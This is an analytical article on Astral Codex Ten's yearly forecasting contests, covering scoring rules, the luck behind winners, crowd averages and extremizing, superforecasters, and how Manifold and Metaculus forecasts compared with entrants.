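# Astral Codex Ten's annual forecasting contests as a test of crowd forecasts

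## How the contests are run and scored

In the yearly Astral Codex Ten forecasting contests, readers of the blog put probabilities on events of the coming year. The blogger Scott Alexander had long published his own predictions, first on Slate Star Codex and then on its successor, Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 two graduate students, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, made this into a contest. Entrants give a percentage for each of a few dozen yes-or-no questions, such as whether Russia will invade Ukraine or whether the Dow Jones index will end the year above 35,000. After the year ends, the organisers score the entries against what happened.

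Prizes are small, and identifying good forecasters is only part of the purpose. In his report on the first contest (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander named three older ideas he wanted to test again: that some people forecast reliably better than others, that a crowd's average does as well as experts, and that prediction markets beat individuals. A year later, in *Who Predicted 2023?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), he noted that someone always comes first out of several thousand entrants, and asked whether a person who needs to know the future should trust that winner or a formula applied to everyone's answers.

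The contests compare several kinds of forecaster. An aggregate combines many people's forecasts of the same event into one, most simply by averaging them. Superforecasters, a term from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually from an earlier tournament. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Metaculus is a forecasting platform that combines users' stated probabilities by formula, without trading. Bots, which are AI programs that enter forecasts without human judgement on each question, joined in 2025. Alexander compares them all by percentile, the share of contest entrants that a forecast outscored.

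### The five editions

Marks and Neyman built the 2022 contest from predictions for the year by Alexander, Vox's Future Perfect team and the journalist Matt Yglesias. They offered 74 questions, eventually scored 71, and drew 508 entrants. Marks limited entrants to five minutes of research per question and barred them from looking at prediction markets. In Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*, Alexander promised the winner "eternal glory" and a free subscription.

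The entry form also showed Alexander's own probability for each event, and anyone who left a question blank received his answer by default. He had put 90% on inflation staying below five percent, so anyone who skipped that question was also assigned 90%, in a year when prices surged. Alexander said most entrants answered everything, but a manual laborer using the name PPV, who tied for third place, said he had skipped many questions and relied on the listed predictions when in doubt. Averaging cancels errors only when people err in different directions, so the shared predictions made the 508 entries equivalent to fewer than 508 independent opinions.

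Alexander ran the 2023 contest himself and split it into Blind Mode and Full Mode. Blind Mode kept the limit of five minutes per question and barred entrants from looking at markets or other entries. When it closed on 10 January, he released all its answers, anonymised. Full Mode entrants had until 1 February and could use those answers, prediction markets and as much research as they liked. Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) set fifty questions and accepted answers from 1% to 99%. Entrants who skipped a question now received the average score for it, so scoring no longer depended on Alexander's answers. He offered at least four $500 prizes, one of them for a randomly chosen entrant.

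Blind Mode drew 3,295 entries, according to Alexander's post opening the second stage, and Full Mode drew 460. These add up to 3,755, but his results post gives a total of 4,215, the figure you get by counting the Full Mode entries twice. The number of people was lower than 3,755 because some, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, entered both modes.

Metaculus has hosted the contest since 2024. Entrants may revise their forecasts until a deadline in January, and only their forecasts at the deadline count. In 2024 the deadline was 21 January, and Metaculus hid its combined forecast until February so that nobody could copy it (Metaculus, *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest*, 2024). The top five entrants shared $2,500, with $1,000 for first place. For the 2025 contest, Metaculus raised the pool to $10,000 and moved the deadline to the end of January (Metaculus, *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest*, 2025).

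In Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025), Alexander wrote that he most looked forward to seeing bots ranked against his best human forecasters. For 2026 the prize pool stayed at $10,000, the deadline moved to 17 January, and entrants could run a bot alongside their own account. Readers suggested every question, and ten of them shared $3,000 for the best suggestions, according to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026). In his call for questions, *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, Alexander rejects "Will Congress do a good job?" but accepts a question about whether a named tracker will show Congress with more than 40% approval after a named date.

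Less has been published about the contests since Metaculus took over. When Alexander opened the 2025 contest, he had not announced the 2024 winners because Metaculus wanted to sort out "some complications" first, which he did not specify. No later post with the 2024 results appears to exist, although an entrant reports in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* that he or she ranked 138th of 2,087 that year. Alexander did announce the 2025 winners, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026), with Wildeford first of 2,975 participants. In his call for questions, however, he gives the number of forecasters in the same contest as more than 4,500, and the Entropic Thoughts blogger counts 4,557. Nobody has explained the difference. Neither year has a published comparison of averages, superforecasters and markets like the ones for 2022 and 2023, so most of the contests'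 evidence about methods comes from two years.

### Turning probabilities into scores

Forecasters often check their calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the things they called 70% likely happened. Marks pointed out that good calibration proves little, because someone who picks a team at random before every basketball game and gives it a 50% chance of winning will end the season almost perfectly calibrated, though the forecasts are worthless. A useful score has to reward people for moving away from 50% in the right direction.

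The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain of the right outcome scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. In 2022 the organisers flipped the sign, so low scores won. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better. Both are "proper" scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

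Metaculus ranks entrants by the peer score, which compares a forecaster's log score with the average of everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the difference between the two, multiplied by 100:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%, and it happens. The person who said 80% has a log score of −0.223. The other two have −0.511 and −0.105, which average −0.308. The difference is 0.085, which is multiplied by 100 to give a peer score of about +8.5.

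| Forecast | Log score if the event happens | Brier score if it happens | Peer score if it happens | Peer score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | 0.16 | −34.7 | +104.0 |
| 80% | −0.22 | 0.04 | +8.5 | 0.0 |
| 90% | −0.11 | 0.01 | +26.2 | −104.0 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. The last two columns show the risk of being confident. The boldest of the three gains 26 points if the event happens and loses 104 if it does not.

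The log score heavily penalizes forecasts near 0% or 100% that turn out wrong. A 99% forecast that fails scores −4.61, which is 3.91 worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. A 99% forecast that succeeds gains only 0.68 over 50%, so it takes six successes to make up for one failure. An entrant who answers forty questions at 70% and gets 28 right, as good calibration would produce, is 3.29 ahead of someone who says 50% every time. One failed 99% forecast on a forty-first question would put that entrant behind. Under the Brier score the entrant would stay ahead, because the penalty for a single answer can't exceed 1.

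In 2022, 11% of entrants did worse than they would have done by answering 50% on every question. In 2023, an all-50% entry would have done very slightly better than a hypothetical entrant who earned the mean score on every question. This doesn't mean that half of the entrants did worse than the all-50% entry, because a few very bad answers can lower the mean a lot. For the same reason, one reader of Astral Codex Ten had worried before the 2023 contest that the "average" score given for a skipped question might turn out worse than the score for answering 50%.

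The raw scores from 2022 may cover fewer questions than reported. Alexander gave 40.21 as the score for answering 50% throughout, which according to a footnote covers the 61 questions for which the organisers had market prices. But each 50% answer carries a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693, so 61 of them come to 42.3. The published figure fits 58 questions much better, and Alexander did not account for the other three. The percentiles should still be valid, provided that Marks and Neyman scored everyone on the same set.

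### Why the winner may have gambled

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts on average, over many questions. But first place goes to one entry in a single year, so an entrant who cares only about winning has no reason to avoid risking a terrible score.

Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, won the 2022 contest with forecasts chosen to maximize his chance of winning. He told Alexander that he had modelled that chance as the probability that his forecasts were accurate, divided by the density of competitors with similar forecasts. He looked for outcomes that other people underrated and settled on a Russian invasion of Ukraine. He reasoned that an invasion would also push inflation, share prices and cryptocurrencies away from what most people expected, so he raised his answers on all of those questions above what he would have given each in isolation. He did no research while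 filling in the form. He thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

Exaggerating at random across fifty unrelated questions is a poor strategy because some of the exaggerated forecasts will be wrong, and the log score penalizes each error heavily. But when one event affects a dozen other answers, a forecaster who correctly bets on that event can gain on all of them at once. Like Kupyn, Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth, exaggerated on purpose. He used his pseudonym to announce that he was being deliberately overconfident, and complained that the form's description of honesty as the best strategy was wrong.

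Even if every entrant forecast honestly, the best forecaster would often not win. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the statistician David Aldous (2021) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The most frequent winners ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters' answers scatter around those, and among one or two hundred such people, someone's errors will happen to lean towards what occurred.

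In an example from Aldous that can be checked by hand, 100 events each have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster answers 50% every time, for a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random will average 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 300 such people of varying accuracy, Aldous expects the winning total to be about 23, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

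The paradox weakened when Aldous made every contestant, including the best, less accurate by at least 5 to 15 points. Better forecasters then won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors are independent. Real entrants read the same news, and in 2022 they read the same list of Alexander's answers, so the simulation is a poor guide to exactly how often a mediocre forecaster wins. It still gives good reason not to read much into a single first-place finish.

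Before the 2023 contest, several readers told Alexander that paying only the top scorer would push people towards extreme answers, and one announced a plan to bet with unreasonably high confidence that nothing would change. Metaculus acknowledged in 2024 that its prizes for the top five differed from its usual prizes, which follow proper scoring. Under the version of the usual prizes introduced in March 2024, each entrant's share of the pool is proportional to the square of their total peer score, and entrants with a negative total get nothing. The payout changed for 2025 so that, as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten put it, entrants "no longer have to gamble to be in the money". The leading entrants received about $100 each.

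Squaring the scores gives forecasters some incentive to take risks. An even chance of 50 or 150 points is worth more than a certain 100, since the squares average 12,500 rather than 10,000. Metaculus considers the formula essentially proper for a tournament with enough independent questions. It is debatable whether three dozen questions are enough, especially since several are about the same US administration.

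### Disputed answers and a second set of winners

After Alexander emailed the 2022 winners, a participant pointed out flaws in how he and the others had settled some questions. Yglesias had predicted that Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire and counted this as true, but she had only said she would step down as Democratic leader. Vox had given itself partial credit for predicting a higher official cost of carbon, which the Biden administration had planned but not adopted. The organisers had recorded that no cabinet-level official resigned, overlooking the resignation of the science adviser Eric Lander.

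The corrections left first and second place unchanged but altered third, fourth and fifth. Alexander honoured both versions, so seven people finished in the top five. Some entrants who had been very confident on these questions moved by a few dozen places. This is unsurprising under the log score, where a 95% answer loses 0.05 points if the organisers rule it right and 3.00 if they rule it wrong. When the 2023 contest opened, one Astral Codex Ten reader listed seven of the fifty questions on which most of their uncertainty was about how the evaluator, usually Alexander, would judge the outcome.

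The scoring rule was a further problem in the 2023 contest. A reader who checked the contest rules when entries opened found that they named the Brier score only as the probable choice, so entrants did not know for certain which rule would apply. Neyman then used what Alexander called the Metaculus scoring function, but a reader pointed out that Metaculus publishes several. While sending out individual scores, the organisers noticed that the criteria allowed two readings, and Alexander published a second set of winners in *Open Thread 320*. It included five new names, among them Datscilly, a forecaster whom Metaculus selects and pays because of a strong record.

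Alexander did not explain what the two readings were. Under the first, Adam, a software product manager, came eighth in Blind Mode with the best score of anyone who answered all fifty questions, so the seven people above him had each skipped at least one. Under the second he came first, which would make sense if the two readings treated skipped questions differently. In Full Mode, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, moved from fourth to first, and Wildeford moved from twelfth to second. Karger and Wildeford have the better claim to have forecast 2023 well, since they did well under both readings, while the original winners of both modes lost first place.

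## Individual forecasters compared with averages of many

The simple average of all entries beat most entrants in both 2022 and 2023, partly because of arithmetic and partly because of who the entrants were.

### Why averaging helps

Take again the three forecasters who gave an event 60%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 76.7%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.070, while the averaged forecast has a squared error of only 0.054. The difference, 0.016, is the variance of the three forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from 76.7%. The same relation holds for any set of forecasts and for either outcome:

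error of the average forecast = average individual error − variance of the forecasts

0.054 = 0.070 − 0.016

If the event doesn't happen, all the errors are much larger, but the averaged forecast's error is still 0.016 lower than the forecasters' average error. That difference is the variance of their forecasts, which can't be negative, so the averaged forecast never does worse than the forecasters do on average. Its advantage is largest when they disagree most.

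The contests used log scores. Under these, the gain from averaging can't be negative, though it doesn't equal the variance of the forecasts as it does under squared error. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) attributes this to the curved shape of proper scoring rules, which means that going from a bad forecast to a middling one improves the score more than going from middling to good. According to a proof in M-Phi's *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022), any combination other than the plain average will, for some possible outcome, have a larger squared error than the average individual.

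But beating the average score is much easier than beating 95% of people. When the event in the example happens, the averaged forecast scores worse than two of the three forecasters. If the same person gave the 90% answer every time and kept being right, that person would always beat the averaged forecast.

Now suppose the three take turns making these forecasts, so that over three questions each person says 60% once, 80% once and 90% once, and all three events happen. Each person's errors add up to 0.21, while the averaged forecast's errors add up to 0.163. The average beats all three people overall, even though on each question two of the three did better than it. An average ranks high when few people are consistently better than the rest, which isn't mathematically guaranteed.

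In the 2025 contest, the Entropic Thoughts blogger placed 218th of 4,557, ahead of about 95% of the field, and was closer to the truth than Metaculus's combined forecast on 13 of 32 yes-or-no questions. Over all 32, the combined forecast still had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21.

### Adjusting the average

For the 2022 contest, Neyman and Marks also tried to improve on the simple average. They published their adjusted forecasts that March, long before most of the questions resolved. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) describes the method.

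The first step was to average odds instead of probabilities, using the geometric mean. Probabilities of 80%, 60% and 90% are odds of 4, 1.5 and 9 to 1. The product of these odds is 54, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is 3.78. That converts back to a probability of 79%, slightly above the simple average of 77%. The method gives more weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%, where small changes in probability are large changes in odds. Unlike the simple average, it can have a larger squared error than the individual forecasts have on average. If the event doesn't happen, the 79% forecast has a squared error of 0.625, compared with an average of 0.603 for the individuals.

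*Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes this step, using the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, while the simple average is 5.5%. If one expert is right and you have no idea which, 5.5% is the correct answer. The lower figure is easier to defend if each expert has evidence against the event that the other lacks.

The second step was extremizing, which means moving the combined forecast further from a starting probability because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, illustrate it with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip. An expert who sees heads should estimate the chance of heads at 2/3. If both see heads, their average is also 2/3, but the two flips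 together justify an estimate of 3/4, which is 1.5 times as far from the starting estimate of 1/2.

Neyman and Marks used Alexander's own forecast as the starting point, since every entrant had seen it. Their reference factor was 1.55, which had worked best on data from Metaculus. They applied it to log odds, the logarithm of the odds:

new log odds = starting log odds + 1.55 × (combined log odds − starting log odds)

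With the three forecasts above, the formula raises the combined 79% to 89% if the starting point is 50%, and to 83% if it is 70%. If Alexander had said 90%, as he did about inflation staying below five percent, the formula would lower the combined forecast to 70%, on the assumption that the entrants had moved down from his number but not far enough.

Extremizing suited a contest in which blank answers defaulted to Alexander's. If a third of the entrants copy the starting forecast, the average log odds move only two thirds as far from it as they would if only the other entrants were averaged, and a factor of 1.5 corrects for this exactly. But Neyman also believed that forecasters who agree closely probably rely on the same information, which makes extremizing less appropriate. He made an ad hoc adjustment for this, so he did not use 1.55 for every question.

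Neyman and Roughgarden asked how much extremizing is safe when you don't know what the experts know. They judged each method by how it performs when the experts' information is arranged in the worst possible way for it. They assumed diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each additional expert's information is worth less when more is already available. They compared each method with a person who has everyone's information and knows how it fits together. With seven experts, trusting one at random guarantees about 14% of the improvement that this person would make over the starting estimate. Averaging guarantees 25%, and averaging with the right amount of extremizing guarantees 31%.

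The factor behind that last guarantee is 1.29 for two experts and approaches 1.73 as their number grows. It is a compromise, because the correct factor is 1 if all the experts have the same information and can be as large as the number of experts if their information is independent. Without diminishing returns, no formula may help at all. For example, if two experts each see one random bit and are asked whether the bits match, each can only say 50%, although together they know the answer. The theory also concerns squared errors in estimates of quantities such as economic growth, so it supports the contest's use of log odds only by analogy.

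There was some evidence that the analogy worked. By March 2022, Jaime Sevilla, whose write-up of the theory Neyman recommended, had compared the methods on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight. The average of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.122, the geometric mean of the odds had 0.116, and the version extremized by a factor of 1.55 had 0.111. Sevilla had chosen 1.55 because it did well on those same questions, so the last score is biased in that method's favor. His best result, 0.106, came from using 36% as the starting point, but that was the share of the questions that had resolved yes, which nobody could have known beforehand.

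In the 2022 contest, the adjustments raised the forecast only from the 84th percentile to the 85th, or about five places among 508 entrants. One year of results is not enough to show that they don't work. Developers of AI forecasting systems now use a similar correction, called Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks forecasts to fit past results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites work by Phan and colleagues in which Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

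### How averages and superforecasters ranked

The percentiles below come from Alexander's Astral Codex Ten report on 2022 and his Astral Codex Ten report on 2023.

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average adjusted by Neyman and Marks | 85th | no figure |
| Median superforecaster | 84th (of 12 people) | 70th (of 56 people) |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
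| Samotsvety | no figure | 98th |

Alexander wrote that the superforecasters' average in 2023 did better than the average of all entrants but worse than Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record. He gave no exact number for the superforecasters' average.

The simple average rose by 11 percentiles between the two years. One Astral Codex Ten reader asked whether this came from having more than six times as many forecasters or from the new scoring rule. The number of forecasters can't explain much of it. If people's errors are equally large, and any two people's errors have the same correlation, then averaging leaves this share of an individual's squared error:

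share left = correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ number of forecasters

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, averaging 12 people leaves 36% of the error, averaging 508 leaves 30.1%, and averaging 3,295 leaves 30.0%. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors people share, so after the first few dozen people, a larger crowd hardly matters. Lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would help far more than adding thousands of entrants.

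The rule change may have caused that, since Blind Mode entrants, unlike the 2022 entrants, were not supposed to see forecasts by Alexander or anyone else. Less copying also leads to more disagreement among forecasts, which increases the average's advantage over the typical entrant.

The scoring may also have affected the result. If Neyman used the peer score in 2023, an average of all entrants could not have received a negative score on any question, and people who skipped a question got zero for it. About half of the Blind Mode entrants skipped at least one. This scoring would help the average against weaker entrants, although skipping evidently did not hurt the seven people who placed above Adam.

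Several events in 2022 also went against the consensus, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the surge in inflation and the Democrats' unexpectedly good results in the Senate elections. When most people err in the same direction, those who bet against the crowd finish ahead of it. Scoring the 2022 entries under the 2023 rule could separate some of these explanations. Alexander published no such comparison, but he released the anonymised entries, so someone else could make one. The 95th percentile may be too high, since a reader who recalculated the 2023 results put the simple average below Manifold, whereas Alexander had put it above.

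The superforecasters' results fit the same arithmetic. Averaging twelve people cancels most of their independent error, so choosing better forecasters can easily outweigh having fewer of them. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported a similar result in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Their Good Judgment Project won a large geopolitical tournament, beating the crowd's simple average by training forecasters, having them work in teams, moving the best into elite teams and refining the formula that combined their answers. Alexander used none of these methods. He averaged the answers of whichever superforecasters entered, and that average still beat the full crowd in both years.

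The median superforecaster fell from the 84th percentile in 2022 to the 70th in 2023. The drop may reflect who took part. Tetlock's team had identified the 12 superforecasters in 2022, while Alexander described the 56 in 2023 more loosely, as people previously declared superforecasters, usually after doing very well in a tournament. The median of only 12 people can also vary a lot by chance. A superforecaster picked at random in 2023 would probably have done worse than the average of everyone's forecasts.

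Samotsvety's 98th-percentile result is limited evidence for teamwork, because one member made the forecasts and ran them by the others, who did not object. The team also could not enter the contest proper, for legal reasons that Alexander found satisfactory. It sent him its answers later, and he had to trust that it had made them in January.

### Picking good forecasters in advance

Personal characteristics were little help in identifying good forecasters. In 2022 older people and liberals had better raw scores, but the differences disappeared when Neyman compared percentile ranks, which a few very bad entries can't distort. Users of LessWrong, a website that teaches reasoning with an emphasis on forecasting, did not significantly outperform others. People who reported an IQ above 150 did almost as well as the superforecasters, but there were few of them, and the result depended on where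 Alexander set the cutoff. For 2023, the reader Jordan Breffle compared Blind Mode entrants' survey answers with their Brier scores. Another reader who looked through the results found no correlation as high as 0.22, so no single answer accounted for 5% of the variation in scores.

A good past result is some evidence of skill. Five of the top 15 entrants from 2022 entered again in 2023, and they averaged the 88th percentile. That is between the 50th percentile, which would be expected if their 2022 results had been all luck, and the near-top finish expected if they had been all skill. When the ranks are converted to a bell curve, these entrants fell from about 2.3 standard deviations above the middle to about 1.2, keeping about half of their lead. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their ranking to luck.

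Five volunteers are too few to settle the matter, and it isn't clear whether they include Karger, who came seventh in 2022. If they do, the other four averaged about the 85th percentile. But they may not include him, because Alexander equates the 88th percentile with 395th place, which fits Blind Mode's 3,295 entries, and the Karger result he reports was in Full Mode. Either way, someone who relied on a randomly chosen returning leader would on average have ranked below the simple average of all entrants.

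Luck can have a large effect on the results of contests of this length. In the example from Aldous, a forecaster who was always ten points off had about a 15% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions. MacKay calculates that the chance falls to 2% over 400 questions, and the same calculation gives 24% for 50 questions, the length of the 2023 contest. Reaching 400 questions would take eight contests of that length.

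Individual forecasters' results vary widely. Alexander ranked at the 54th percentile in 2022 and the 88th in 2023. The Entropic Thoughts blogger appeared consistently skilled in the annual contests, with a Brier score of 0.21 in both 2024 and 2025 and ranks around the 93rd and 95th percentiles. In the quarterly tournaments the blogger also lists, however, they finished 552nd out of 709 one quarter and 17th out of 1,002 the next.

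Karger has a better case than most for being an exception. He came seventh of 508 in 2022 and fifth in 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten. But his 2023 entry was partly an aggregate. He collected Manifold's prices and compared them with the superforecasters' Blind Mode answers, keeping only superforecasters who had given the S&P 500 and Bitcoin each a 30% to 80% chance of rising during the year. Karger thought anyone outside that range was unreasonably claiming to know much more than the financial markets. He could apply this test in January, without waiting for any outcomes.

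He then used his own judgement where he strongly disagreed. On six questions, his final forecast was more than 15 points away from the average of Manifold and his chosen superforecasters. He also gave the superforecasters less weight where news had broken since they answered.

A reader objected that it was unfair to credit Karger with beating Metaculus when he could see its forecasts. Alexander called this a good point but replied that most other Full Mode entrants had not beaten Metaculus. Access alone therefore doesn't explain Karger's result, though it makes 2023 a test of how well he improves on other people's forecasts. His seventh place in 2022, when the rules barred entrants from looking at markets, is better evidence of how well he forecasts alone. Careful work also wasn't necessary for a top score in 2023. Douglas Campbell, an economist who runs a prediction market, had the highest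 score under the original scoring, and he told Alexander that he had mostly not done much research beyond consulting Metaculus on a few questions.

Wildeford's record is longer. He came 20th of 508 in 2022, and in 2023 he came 12th in Full Mode and 65th in Blind Mode. The Blind Mode result put him around the 98th percentile, above the simple average, with five minutes per question and no markets to copy. He then won the 2025 contest, and in Astral Codex Ten Alexander wrote that he "regularly makes the top 20 or so". He also placed 14th of 421 in a separate set of forecasts about AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

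Luck is a poor explanation for Karger's and Wildeford's later results, particularly Wildeford's, because Alexander had named both in his first report, in 2022, before either repeated the performance. Still, among thousands of entrants, a few will have several good years by chance, and Alexander did not report how most of the others he profiled in 2022 did later.

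## Prediction markets and Metaculus compared with simple averages

In 2022, prediction market prices beat the simple average and almost every individual entrant. In 2023, Manifold's prices scored below the simple average, while Metaculus's combined forecast finished near the top. Both sites turn many people's opinions into one probability, Manifold through trading and Metaculus by combining individual forecasts.

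### How each site produces a probability

By the time of the 2023 contest, Manifold ran its yes-or-no markets through an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. Each market has a pool of Yes shares and No shares. A Yes share pays 1 unit of play money if the event happens, and a No share pays 1 unit if it doesn't. In the simplest version, the price is:

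probability = No shares in the pool ÷ all shares in the pool

A pool with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares gives a probability of 50%. If a trader thinks this is too low and spends 50 units on Yes, the program turns the money into 50 Yes shares and 50 No shares and adds them to the pool, which then holds 150 of each. It then gives the trader enough Yes shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to 10,000. That leaves 66.7 Yes shares in the pool, so the trader receives 83.3, and the price rises to 150 ÷ 216.7, or 69%. Anyone who thinks 69% is too high can buy No shares and push the price back down.

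A bet of 200 units can raise the price from 50% to 90% in a small pool, but only to 52% in a pool ten times as large. New users had 1,000 units to spend in early 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

Metaculus's standard aggregate, the community prediction, is the weighted median of each user's latest forecast, with more weight on recent forecasts. Half of the total weight lies on either side of the weighted median. Suppose five users forecast 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 90%, in that order, and their weights run from 1 for the oldest forecast to 5 for the newest. The total weight is 15, and counting up from the lowest forecast, the running total passes 7.5 at 70%, which is the combined forecast. It would still be 70% if the last user had said 99% instead of 90%. Metaculus users can't buy extra influence when they feel surer, whereas Manifold traders can move the price further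 by spending more.

Metaculus has used more than one formula to combine forecasts, so results from different years may reflect different methods. Astral Codex Ten describes the 2023 aggregate as weighted by users' past performance and a proprietary algorithm. *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, an announcement from around the start of 2025 about a Metaculus contest, refers to a recency-weighted community prediction. The 2025 figure below probably uses that formula.

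| Contest | Market prices | Metaculus | Metaculus formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 99.5th percentile | not compared | none |
| 2023 | 89th percentile | 99.5th percentile | weighted by past performance |
| 2024 | no published result | no published result | unknown |
| 2025 | no published result | Brier score of 0.17 on 32 questions | probably recency-weighted |

### Where the markets gained in 2022

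The 2022 market prices beat 506 of the 508 entrants. Alexander had expected little from them, writing in Astral Codex Ten in March 2022 that most came from Manifold markets with only one or two bets, and that they were "wildly off everyone else's guesses". Where the prices differed from the entrants' average, they were sometimes further from the outcome and sometimes closer. They implied a 36% chance that Ethereum would end the year above 0.05 bitcoin, which it did, while the entrants' average was 84%. They also implied a 14% chance that Google would widely allow remote work, which it did not, while the average was 52%.

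Some of the "market" figures were partly guesswork. For the question about unemployment falling below 5%, Marks found a real-money market on whether it would ever exceed 6%. He converted that price to an 80% chance by a method he called "completely unprincipled" and combined it with a Manifold price of 49% to get 73%. For the question about interest rates, he used a reader's estimate of 84%, based on futures prices.

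On the 58 questions with a market score, the market prices had a total log score of 26.6 and the simple average had 32.0. Lower scores were better that year. The markets scored better on 35 questions, worse on 20, and the same to two decimal places on three.

Nine questions produced most of the markets' 5.4-point lead. Five about the Dow, inflation and interest rates contributed 2.4 points, and three about Democratic losses in Congress contributed 1.7. Another 0.9 came from the question of whether Manifold would still be active at the end of the year. The market price was 91%, while the entrants averaged 37%, close to the 30% that Alexander had printed on the form. On the other 49 questions combined, the markets led by about half a point.

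Alexander's forecasts probably made the entrants less accurate on several of the nine. He had given a 90% chance that the Dow would end above 35,000; the entrants averaged 80%, and the market price was 54%. He had given an 80% chance that Democrats would lose at least two Senate seats; the entrants averaged 81%, and the market price was 53%. Neither happened. So the markets ranked high in 2022 partly because the entrants they competed against shared Alexander's mistakes.

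### Testing the explanations for the reversal

After the 2022 result, Alexander thought it plausible that larger markets would "totally blow away all other participants" in 2023. Manifold's markets did grow, averaging about 150 traders each and ranging from 80 to 1,500, but their prices reached only the 89th percentile. Alexander noted that the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have done better. He wrote that the market mechanism seemed to be "subtracting value" and suggested that someone check.

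His first explanation for the 2022 result was that traders could research for as long as they liked, while entrants had five minutes per question. But traders had the same advantage over Blind Mode entrants in 2023, and Manifold still finished below the average. The median scores in Blind Mode and Full Mode were also almost the same, although Full Mode allowed unlimited research. People chose their mode, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it gives no sign that more research time helps the typical entrant much.

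The date of the prices may matter more. The 2022 rules (Marks, 2022) let people enter until 14 February, and the futures prices behind the interest-rate estimate were from that day. Many entrants had presumably answered earlier, with older news. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine ten days after the deadline. The market price for a major flare-up in that conflict was 76% and the entrants' average was 53%, but the difference added less than 0.4 points to the markets' lead. Fresher news about inflation and share prices could account for more of the lead.

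Manifold did poorly in 2023 even though the timing of its forecasts should have helped. Alexander placed the market results between their January and February scores, so the prices partly reflected news from after Blind Mode had closed.

Marks and Neyman preferred a different explanation for 2022, that only the most knowledgeable people bet on a given question, while the contest encouraged everyone to answer every question. This is plausible for markets with one or two bets. But traders also chose their questions in 2023, so self-selection explains the reversal only if the larger markets attracted less knowledgeable people. The published results don't show whether they did.

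A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the 2023 market prices gave too much weight to a few individuals. The reader argued that the size of a bet reflects a trader's wealth and appetite for risk as well as their knowledge, and that poor forecasters are often overconfident. At one point a single user owned most of the Yes shares on question 14 and had pushed the price to about 90%, but the event did not happen. A 90% forecast that fails has a log score of −2.30, compared with −0.69 for a 50% forecast.

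Other traders don't always correct such a price, even when they could profit by doing so. Insight Prediction, the real-money market run by Douglas Campbell, took nearly $400,000 in bets on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. On the eve of the invasion, its price for an invasion was still only 78%, which Campbell attributed partly to one user who had bought the vast majority of the No shares. He admitted that he could have moved the price himself, and pointed out that traders who made $20,000 could have made $200,000. On Manifold, Alexander once spent play money to correct the price in the site's largest market, which was about Ukraine, but the price soon returned to its earlier level.

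Dominant traders alone can't explain the reversal, because the 2022 markets were even smaller. But when one or two people set a price, its accuracy depends heavily on who they happen to be, so large differences between years are unsurprising.

### A recalculation of the 2023 result

Manifold may not have done worse than the simple average. Another reader compared Manifold's prices at the Blind Mode deadline with the entrants' answers and got a different order from Alexander's chart. The median of the answers came first, Manifold was just behind, and the simple average came last. The log score gave the same order. The median and Manifold differed by less than 0.69 in total log score over about fifty questions, which means the probabilities they gave to the whole set of outcomes were less than a factor of two apart. One badly mistaken price, like the one on question 14, could have decided which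 came first.

The reader asked whether they had made a mistake, but nobody replied, so the conflict is unresolved. The dates probably don't explain it, because the later prices in Alexander's comparison should have favoured Manifold. If the reader is right, a market of about 150 traders roughly matched the best simple summary of more than 3,000 answers. The median's advantage over the simple average would also make sense, because a few extreme answers can shift an average but hardly affect a median.

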